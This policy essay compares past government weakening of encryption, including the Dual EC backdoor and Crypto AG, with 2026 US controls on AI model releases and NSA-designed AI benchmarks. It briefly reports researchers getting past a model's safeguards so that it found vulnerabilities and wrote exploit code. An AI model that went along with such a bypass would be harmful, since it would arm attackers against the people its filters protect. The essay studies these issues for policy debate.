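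(Public keys are longer than the keys in the table because an attacker can break them by factoring a number, which is much quicker than trying every value.)

The researchers scanned servers and found that about 37 percent of those with browser-trusted certificates would accept the export-grade method. In May 2015 another team described Logjam, which used a weakness in the connection protocol itself to force a similar downgrade. About 8 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to it. These figures cover servers that an attacker could have exploited, and nobody knows how many attacks took place.

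Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of splitting encryption into domestic and export grades. The weak option existed only because of the export rules, though the engineers who left it running unused for fifteen years and the programmers responsible for the browser bug also deserve some of the blame.

A version of a hosted AI model would be much less likely to linger like this, because the developer can withdraw it for everyone in a few hours, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026.

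### The order of 12 June 2026

Until then, export controls on AI had mostly covered chips. The Biden administration had added model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", which the NSA would decide with the help of a classified benchmark. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order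 stated that nothing in its section on the framework authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

One week later Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

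As with the encryption rules, a rule aimed at foreigners also affected Americans because the seller could not separate the two groups, but this time it happened much faster. Software companies in the 1990s could at least keep selling a weaker product.

The reported trigger was a way around a safeguard, found by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they could prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. So in this case the state objected that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak and pressed for more restriction.

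The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws found with the bypass were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without one. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

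Anthropic had obvious reasons to play the problem down, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. But it named the models it had tested, whereas the government did not publish its evidence. The comparison with weaker models is fairly persuasive evidence that this bypass gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that nobody would soon have found a worse one, and Anthropic says that perfect resistance to such techniques is probably impossible for now.

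Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The approval covered a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed off the market until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

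By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It applies to Americans as well as foreigners, so here too an export control changed the product at home.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, first to a small set of government-approved partners. The article calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed and opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI said publicly that it was doing so at the government's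 request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July.

In response to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official said that no permission was "required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said the executive order bars any mandatory licence.

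The order's wording is narrower than that. It does not create a licensing power, but it also does not stop the government from using powers it has under other laws. Just Security argues that the President could not have set up mandatory licensing through the order, because he would have needed a statute and the order does not invoke one. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for its letter to Anthropic. So the official can be right about the framework and still leave out what matters most to a developer, which is what may happen to a company that refuses.

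In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the letter implicitly threatened every other developer and that the framework is now voluntary in name only. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos. A company might cooperate with such a review simply because it also worried about hackers. But Sacks said that the government made a request, Anthropic refused, and the order followed, which supports Conner's argument. No other refusal is on record, so developers have only that one example of how the government responds.

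The framework is still hard to judge because the administration, which reportedly completed it in early August, declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it.

None of this rules out giving the government such a power. In June, days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Conner, who is otherwise very critical of the administration, accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. Both want that power to come with published standards and protection against favouritism, and Conner also wants court review.

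### Is answering a prompt an "export"?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department uses these letters to privately inform one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once, without public comment. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

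The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The law firm Mayer Brown analysed the letter's legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also relied on a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the fear of such misuse had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it finds no precedent for applying that rule to all foreigners regardless of their country or purpose.

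Commerce faces a harder problem because its rules apply to exports, and an ordinary user of Fable 5 receives only text, while the weights stay on computers in the United States. Commerce can point to the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national in America counts as sending it to that person's home country. This fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights, but it fits a customer much less well, because a deemed export requires the company to release the technology itself.

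Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several reasons to doubt that answering a prompt is a release. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown adds that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the department's website, officials told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. This suggests that existing law does not cover remote access, though legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

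Commerce could reply that a rival with access to a model can use it to build a similar one. In a process called distillation, the rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. It is difficult to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology when reverse engineering does not do the same for finished programs.

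Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and tools for cyberattacks can be controlled items. A working exploit that a model wrote for a foreign user might therefore itself be an export, even if a recipe or a poem would not. This is probably the government's best argument, but it supports a control on dangerous answers, while Commerce's letter covered the models as a whole. To justify a complete ban on that basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

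Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public. The Harvard essay, which came after the letter, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay seems right about ordinary users, but the case for controlling the weights is much stronger.

A court may never settle this. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority and that the model is a form of information that Congress has protected from some trade controls. The second argument resembles Bernstein's. There is no reported ruling as of early December 2026, and the government may now argue that the case is moot because it has lifted the order. Bernstein's case ended in much the same way after the rules changed. If Legion's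 does too, Commerce will keep this power without a judge having ruled on whether it is lawful.

The department has also not clearly written that power into its published rules. Its largest recent change, a 132-page rule of 16 November, is about hardware. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes limits on selling AI chips to overseas data centres that might serve companies from embargoed countries such as China, and new licence requirements for five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil. It does not mention access to models. Commerce again used the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and comment, though it did publish this rule.

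### Could a licence buy weaker limits on government use?

In the 1990s the government openly used export licences to get access for itself. It could try the same with AI by letting a developer release a model on condition that the Pentagon or the police may use it without the developer's usual limits. The June order shows how much pressure the government could apply. A developer earns nothing from a hosted model while it is switched off, a rival may be days from launching a competing model, and an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately and names a single company. Officials could raise the condition in a meeting about lifting the letter, without putting it in the letter itself.

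When Anthropic got its models back, it promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, a significant amount of computing power and advance copies of its threat reports. It described these promises partly as an extension of its existing work, so not all of them were made in exchange for the licence. None of them loosens the two limits that Anthropic had refused to drop for the Pentagon, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

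Some people suspected that the Pentagon dispute lay behind the order anyway. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated it, writing that it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of the building. The government also reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. Conner goes further, saying it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding control over what a model may say as a condition of release, but he offers no evidence that this has happened.

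The known facts fit a security scare better than a hidden bargain. The Amazon report existed, whatever its importance, and the department lifted the order after Anthropic fixed the problem the report described. OpenAI, which had already signed a Pentagon contract, still had to hold back its model for two weeks, though it got a request rather than an order like Anthropic's. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court over the military limits in late September. If Anthropic had traded those limits for its licence, the two sides would have had much less reason to keep litigating.

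That evidence covers one company in one summer. The best proof of such a bargain would be a message or draft licence in which an official tied approval to a developer's usage policy, or to an "any lawful use" clause that let the government use the model for anything the law allows. Legion's lawsuit could reveal such a document if it gets far enough, and so could Congress, where several senators have already asked the administration about the framework.

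The conditions Commerce set for a licence would also suggest its motive. Asking for a tighter filter or better user identity checks makes sense if it is worried about foreign hackers. Demanding that American agencies be free to use the model for surveillance would do nothing to keep the model from foreigners, so it would be a strong sign that Commerce was using the licence as a bargaining tool.

Failing that, someone could compare how the government treats different developers. It would be suspicious if companies that accept its contract terms regularly got equally capable models out sooner than companies that don't, though a slower review might also reflect weaker safeguards. Two cases are far too few for this comparison. It would take perhaps a dozen releases, with public start and end dates for each review and some account of what the testers found. While the framework stays secret, nobody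 outside the government and the companies can assemble that record. Gore announced the terms of his bargain in 1996, so people could at least argue about them.

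## How did the NSA influence encryption standards, and could AI testing be influenced the same way?

Export licensing let officials influence products one company at a time. A technical standard can affect many companies' products at once, because most engineers use an encryption method that a trusted body has approved instead of designing their own. NIST's encryption standards apply to civilian federal agencies, so companies that sell to those agencies have to comply, and they often use the same method in their other products. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) write in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that industries outside the United States often adopt the standards too. Whoever decides the details of a standard therefore affects products used all over the world.

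### DES: a shorter key and a stronger cipher

In 1973 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for proposals for a cipher to protect sensitive government data. It had no cryptographers on staff, so the NSA evaluated the submissions. IBM supplied the design that became DES.

IBM wanted a 64-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES). An internal NSA history, released decades later, confirms that the agency pressed for 48 bits and settled for 56. This made trying every key 256 times faster than it would have been with 64 bits. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could find a DES key in a day. Few organisations other than the NSA could have justified building one.

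Critics also worried about the cipher's S-boxes, the tables it uses to replace one group of bits with another. Nobody would explain how IBM and the NSA had chosen them, and some people suspected a backdoor. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. It worked well against several other ciphers, but DES was surprisingly resistant, and most changes to the tables made DES weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the attack since 1974, had chosen the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. The NSA's history gives the agency some credit for the stronger tables.

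The NSA helped protect DES against sophisticated attacks but left its key short enough for a well-funded attacker to find by trying every possibility. Critics had suspected both the key and the tables, and for more than fifteen years they had no way to find out that only their concern about the key was justified.

### How Dual EC worked

The NSA's later intervention was much harder to defend. It involved random numbers, which software needs to make keys that nobody can guess. A computer collects a little true randomness, for instance from small variations in its hardware, and a formula called a random number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps an internal value called its state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every number that follows, including the keys.

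Dual EC was one of four random number generators that NIST approved in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, here a set of points whose x- and y-coordinates satisfy a particular equation. Adding two points, by a special rule, gives another point on the curve, and adding together s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can quickly calculate sP from s and P, but finding s from P and sP would take an ordinary computer longer than anyone could wait.

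The standard specifies two points, P and Q, which everyone can see. The state, s, is a secret 256-bit number. In each round the generator uses it twice:

- For the output, it calculates sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and releases the other 240.
- For the next state, it calculates sP and takes the x-coordinate.

An outsider who sees the output can't work back to s. However, P is some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. Nobody can practically find d by looking at P and Q, but a person who made the points could have chosen d first and calculated the points from it. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out what that person could then do:

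1. Collect one 240-bit output. Web servers send some of their random numbers openly when they set up a secure connection.
2. Try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. Each gives a possible x-coordinate, and the curve's equation supplies the y-coordinate. The correct guess gives the point sQ.
3. Multiply that point by d. The result is d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.
4. Take the x-coordinate of sP, which is the generator's next state.
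5. Run the generator forward from each guess, discard the guesses that don't match its later output, and use the surviving one to predict everything else.

To see why step 3 works, suppose d is 5 and s is 3. The attacker sees 3Q and multiplies it by 5 to get 15Q. Since P is 5Q, 15Q is the same point as 3P, so the attacker has computed sP without knowing s.

Dropping 16 bits hardly slows this down. If the generator had dropped 128 bits, the attacker would have had more than 10³⁸ possibilities to try, and d would have been useless.

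The original design had one drawback for an attacker. A user could mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request for numbers. The attacker could still calculate sP, but the extra input had already changed s, so sP no longer gave the next state. In March 2007 NIST revised the standard so that the generator updated its state once more at the end of each request, before the next extra input went in. The attacker could now calculate this updated state and had only to guess the input. The official reason for the change was to protect numbers already produced if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues reply that a simpler change would have protected those numbers better without also repairing the backdoor.

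No outsider has ever published d, so in 2014 a larger team that included Bernstein and colleagues tested the attack by putting their own P and Q, for which they knew d, into four software libraries. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they could break one of RSA Security's libraries in at most about two seconds, while Microsoft's took up to three hours. OpenSSL, a free library, could take much longer because it added extra input, but it had a bug that stopped Dual EC from working at all, so probably nobody had used Dual EC there.

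### From ANSI to NIST

The NSA designed Dual EC, but none of the documents NIST published at the time appear to have said so. The agency first took the design to standards bodies where few academic cryptographers would see it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) charges high membership fees, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits only national standards bodies.

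In 2003 ISO had its own draft standard for generating random numbers, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted, 19 approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page replacement based on ANSI's unfinished work. The replacement included Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005. Meanwhile, NIST was preparing its own version, with nearly the same text as ANSI's. It released a draft in December 2005, allowed six and a half weeks for comments, and adopted the standard in June 2006.

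Some people had noticed the problem by then. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson where Q came from. Johnson, who had presented the design at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was essentially the public key for "some random private key". That private key is effectively d. He added that Q could instead have been generated in a standard way, which would have made d very hard for anyone to know, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

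Two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005. Certicom applied for a patent on it, but apparently nobody there told ANSI. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did tell ANSI that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, that it already had devices that used them and needed certification, and that other users could reasonably make their own. NIST then added instructions for making new points but advised users against it. Its certification rules allowed only the NSA's points, so a company that made its own could not get the certificate that federal buyers required.

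Other cryptographers criticised the quality of the generator's numbers, which should have no bias. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian researcher, showed that they were noticeably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his result that May. NIST adopted the design in June without fixing the bias.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the backdoor publicly in August 2007, at a conference in California. They showed that whoever made the points might know d, but they couldn't show that anyone did. NIST kept the standard, writing that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. Dozens of commercial libraries offered Dual EC, although most cryptographers assumed nobody would use it because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. RSA Security had made it the default in its own library, reportedly in return for $10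 million from the NSA.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The *Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw. It also reported that the agency had privately called pushing the standard on the international group "a challenge in finesse". Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and reopened it for comment. NIST withdrew the generator in April 2014.

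In a talk that May, Richard George, the former NSA technical director, said the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to use anything so ugly and slow. This innocent explanation could account for the certification request, but not for why the NSA would pay a company to make the generator the default for its customers, or why it stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q. The evidence that the NSA kept d is circumstantial, since d has never become public, but it is very strong.

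### Why NIST deferred, and what it changed

Congress had tried to keep NIST and the NSA apart. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for civilian standards and told it to draw on the NSA for "technical advice and assistance". A 1989 agreement between the agencies gave the NSA more control than Congress seems to have intended. It set up a working group with three members from each agency, but either agency could take a dispute to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense. Kostyuk and Landau think Defense was extremely likely to win such disputes. The NSA members overrode the NIST members on Clipper and on a standard for digital signatures. The public did not know about these arguments, so it looked as though NIST had wanted those results.

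NIST also lacked the staff to check the NSA's work. It had four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC. In the margin of one draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys".

The success of the contest to replace DES may have made NIST less careful. Between 1997 and 2001, NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open competition. Fifteen teams entered, researchers published attacks on each other's designs, and a Belgian entry won. The NSA did not enter, and it later approved AES for classified information. After that, NIST did not expect the NSA to act as an adversary. NIST's staff found no evidence that anyone had corrupted Dual EC, but they did not ask whether someone could have done so, even though it was possible.

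After the leaks, NIST reviewed its own conduct and invited outside experts to do the same. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, wanted all of NIST's communications with the NSA about standards to be in writing and public. The new rules NIST published in 2016 meet part of that request. NIST accepts proposals for standards only in writing, and if the NSA helps to design a standard, NIST names the agency, though not necessarily the individuals. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, but by 2019 NIST had more than tripled its number of cryptographers. It also hosts five or six visiting researchers a year, some of them sponsored by foreign governments.

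Trust in NIST largely came back. When NIST asked for new ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from 25 countries. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who had helped review NIST's conduct, said it was doing the best it could in a difficult position. Kostyuk and Landau attribute the recovery partly to NIST's reforms and the goodwill left over from AES, but they conclude that no other organisation could have taken over. One senior cryptographer told them that if NIST picks an algorithm, people use it all over the world. So some of the 82 submissions reflect how useful NIST is, not necessarily how much people trust it.

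### A suspicion that weakened

Dual EC also made people look harder at other numbers the NSA had supplied, particularly the seeds used to generate the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Certificates based on these curves secure much of the web. Each seed is an arbitrary-looking number that a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, turns into part of a curve's equation. Nobody could therefore have picked a weak curve and worked backwards to a seed, but the NSA could have tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

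The origin of the seeds used to generate the elliptic curves in FIPS 186-4 was never officially explained. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* reports that Weis asked NIST for its records, and that NIST replied in 2019 that it had none. The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the NSA, had produced the seeds by hashing a joke about deserving a raise and then forgotten the exact words.

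Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gave a more mundane explanation in October 2026. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number function, which somebody had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes confirming this independently by writing his own version of the program and getting the same seeds. The seed for the popular P-256 curve, for instance, comes from a clock reading of 16 August 1997.

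This leaves the NSA very little room for manipulation. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have picked any of them, and then any of the first 16 usable curves each one produced, it would have had about a billion curves to choose from, or 30 bits of choice. Bernstein and Lange had described a way to plant a weakness that needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many curves. Valsorda concludes that the discovery completely rules out their method. He can't explain why roughly half of the usable seeds never appeared in the standard, but his estimate allows generously for this by counting 16 curves for each second.

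Few specialists had seriously worried about the curves, and some accusers had interests of their own. Bernstein, for example, designed a competing curve. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that in the early 1990s, supporters of RSA accused the NSA of putting a backdoor into a rival signature method, which the NSA may have favoured partly because RSA's licences were expensive. Still, if somebody had written down in 2000 how the program worked, nobody would have had to guess about it for 26 years.

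### The argument over post-quantum standards

Elliptic curves are now being phased out because a large quantum computer could compute s from sP. In 2015 the NSA advised partners that had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on the move, and to prepare for quantum-resistant ciphers instead. Kostyuk and Landau note that nobody outside the agency could tell whether it feared quantum computers or knew of some weakness in the existing standards.

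In 2024 NIST published a replacement called ML-KEM, which two computers can use to agree on a key. The current debate is whether to use it alone or together with an elliptic curve, a combination called a hybrid. An attacker has to break both parts of a hybrid to read anything. The NSA requires ML-KEM for secret government systems but does not require a hybrid. It says that it is confident in ML-KEM and that a second layer adds complexity, which makes mistakes more likely. The French and German security agencies recommend hybrids.

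Bernstein is again the most prominent critic. In 2025 he fought a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, to define a web encryption option that used ML-KEM alone. He argued that the NSA was using its purchasing power to spread a less safe option, and that the extra layer in a hybrid adds almost no overhead. His best example is SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard. Google and Cloudflare tried it on real web traffic in 2019, and in 2022 researchers broke it in about an hour on one processor core. The traffic stayed safe only because the companies had used a hybrid.

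Supporters of the proposal pointed out that nobody would have to choose the option and that companies supplying the NSA's customers needed it. Unlike Dual EC, ML-KEM has no fixed P and Q that someone could have prepared in advance, because each key comes with fresh random values in their place. Its designers were mostly European academics, and cryptographers spent years attacking it in public before NIST adopted it.

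I think Bernstein is right about the engineering, but only in the sense that a low-overhead second layer is sensible while the mathematics is so new.

His suspicion of the NSA's motives has much less support, since nobody has produced evidence that the agency can break ML-KEM. He also has a stake in the outcome, because most hybrids use the curve he designed, and he worked on a rival to ML-KEM that NIST did not choose.

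### Who writes the tests for AI?

AI developers do not build their models to a government standard, so an agency has no formula like Dual EC's to tamper with. The closest thing is a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers and sometimes a pass mark. A benchmark only measures a model, but developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks that matter to them.

That gives the author of a test some influence over safeguards. If an agency scored every refusal as a wrong answer, a developer whose sales or release date depended on the score would have a reason to train its model to refuse less often. If it sold the same model to everyone, all its users would get the less restrictive version, though nobody had ordered the developer to remove safeguards. The pass mark matters too, much as key length did for DES. An agency that moved it could bring one company's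 model under review and leave a competitor's out.

No public evidence shows that a US agency has rigged an AI test in either way. But the June 2026 executive order puts the NSA in a strong position, since the agency decides which models the framework covers. Under the text in the Federal Register, the NSA also develops the classified benchmark, which measures how well models can hack, with the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. Before deciding that a model is covered, the NSA's director must consult several named officials, but not NIST's director. The order involves NIST only in designing the process, when officials consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. This roughly reverses the arrangement Congress made in 1987, which gave NIST the lead and the NSA an advisory role.

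The administration has withheld other details besides the framework's text. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that in early August the White House would not say when companies would start using the framework. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

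It makes sense to involve the NSA because few organisations know as much about hacking. It also makes sense to keep the tasks secret, because a published list could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the answers, which would make the scores meaningless. An elected government can also reasonably decide which hacking abilities threaten the country. The benchmark covers only those abilities, so it gives the NSA no formal say over whether a model is politically neutral or refuses too much.

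The NSA also hacks foreign systems, so it may value a model that would be dangerous in other hands. The order says the government's access should be subject to limits on use and disclosure, but the public can't see what limits the framework sets. As is usual for such orders, it also says that it gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have to find another law to sue under.

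### NIST's AI centre

NIST tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examined GPT-5.6 before its general release. The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. That September, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included a test of how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. A government tester has therefore already graded political content. But the center published its findings, so others could dispute them, which isn't possible with the purchasing agency's undisclosed tests.

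Political pressure on NIST's AI work has also been public. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks. People can object to that openly, as they did to Clipper. Nothing comparable to Johnson's email has come to light from the AI centre.

Some of NIST's newer tests are less open. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models on exclusive data. Private companies write tests too. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) covers DualChem, a Scale AI benchmark meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. Scale AI sells data to AI developers, and Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. These ties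 don't make DualChem biased, but an agency relying on it should know about them, just as NIST's readers should have known who designed Dual EC.

### Which reforms would carry over?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's most important outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same goes for the tests, and NIST's reforms after Dual EC offer a starting point:

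| NIST's practice since Dual EC | Equivalent for an AI test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Accept proposals only in writing | Record who proposed each task, scoring rule and pass mark | Some of the record would be classified, so only cleared inspectors could read all of it |
| Name any agency that helped with the design | State which tests the NSA or a company wrote | Very little; authorship reveals no answers |
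| Employ enough experts to reject the NSA's advice | Let the AI centre rerun the NSA's tests and publish a disagreement | Pay, security clearances and the NSA's seniority |
| Invite outsiders to attack a draft | Publish old tasks once they are out of use | Outsiders would find flaws only after the test had affected decisions |

The last reform carries over least well. Anyone can examine a cipher in full before using it, because its security depends only on the key, but publishing an AI test that is still in use spoils it. As a partial remedy, an agency could publish a cryptographic hash of the complete test before using it, then release the test itself a year or two later. Anyone could then hash the released version and check that the hashes matched. This would stop the agency from quietly changing the questions or the pass mark after seeing a particular company's results, though it would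 not prove that the test was fair.

The agency could also explain its pass mark without revealing any tasks, for instance by saying that a covered model can break into a typical company network without human help. Outside evaluators could then compare the NSA's decisions with their own tests. Repeated findings that the NSA treated equally capable models differently would be good evidence of favouritism.

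NIST had an incentive to reform that the NSA lacks in AI testing. It needed cryptographers from around the world to volunteer their work, and they could have refused if its reforms had not satisfied them. AI developers are formally free to decline to join the framework, but after what happened to Anthropic in June, few are likely to do so even if they distrust the test.

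## How were encryption products weakened in secret, and could AI models be?

Outsiders can find a flaw in a public standard by reading it closely, as Ferguson and Shumow did with Dual EC. Companies usually keep the inner workings of their products private, so fewer outsiders have a chance to notice a weakness that an agency gets into the product itself. The agency also needs fewer people to cooperate than it would to weaken a standard.

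### The SIGINT Enabling Project

The NSA described this practice most plainly in three pages of a budget, which request funding for its SIGINT Enabling Project (SIGINT means signals intelligence, the interception of communications). In September 2013, the newspapers that reported on Dual EC also revealed this project. In the leaked pages, *Computer Network Operations SIGINT Enabling* (2013), the NSA requested $254.9 million and 141 civilian posts for 2013. The project had cost $298.6 million in 2011.

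The NSA wrote that it engaged American and foreign technology companies "to covertly influence and/or overtly leverage their commercial products' designs". The changes would let the agency exploit the products, but their security would remain intact for "the consumer and other adversaries". The NSA planned to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and to influence standards for public-key technology. Its goals for the year included full access to a major internet voice and text messaging service.

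This is strong evidence of what the NSA intended, because it was explaining itself in secret to the people who funded it, but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because an agency asking for money has reason to promise a lot. The published copy names no company and leaves out the examples. Some of the money paid for open cooperation, and some for network data from willing carriers. About $215 million was for contract services, but the document doesn't identify the contractors or show whether any of them sold weakened products.

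The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only it can use (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018, *Where Did I Leave My Keys*). In several of the known cases, others could use the weakness too.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, The Washington Post's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company. The newspaper and its broadcasting partners had obtained internal histories from both agencies, and officials did not dispute that the histories were authentic.

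The arrangement began with a dinner in Washington in 1951. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with his friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In the 1960s Hagelin needed help with electronics, and the NSA designed the inner workings of a new model, the H-460, which went on sale in 1967. Such machines hide a message by mixing it with a stream of characters that look random. The NSA made the stream repeat often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes decrypt them in seconds when it might otherwise have needed months.

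In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND bought the Swiss company Crypto AG for about $5.75 million, using a Liechtenstein law firm to conceal their ownership. Crypto sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. Only one member of the new board knew the CIA was involved.

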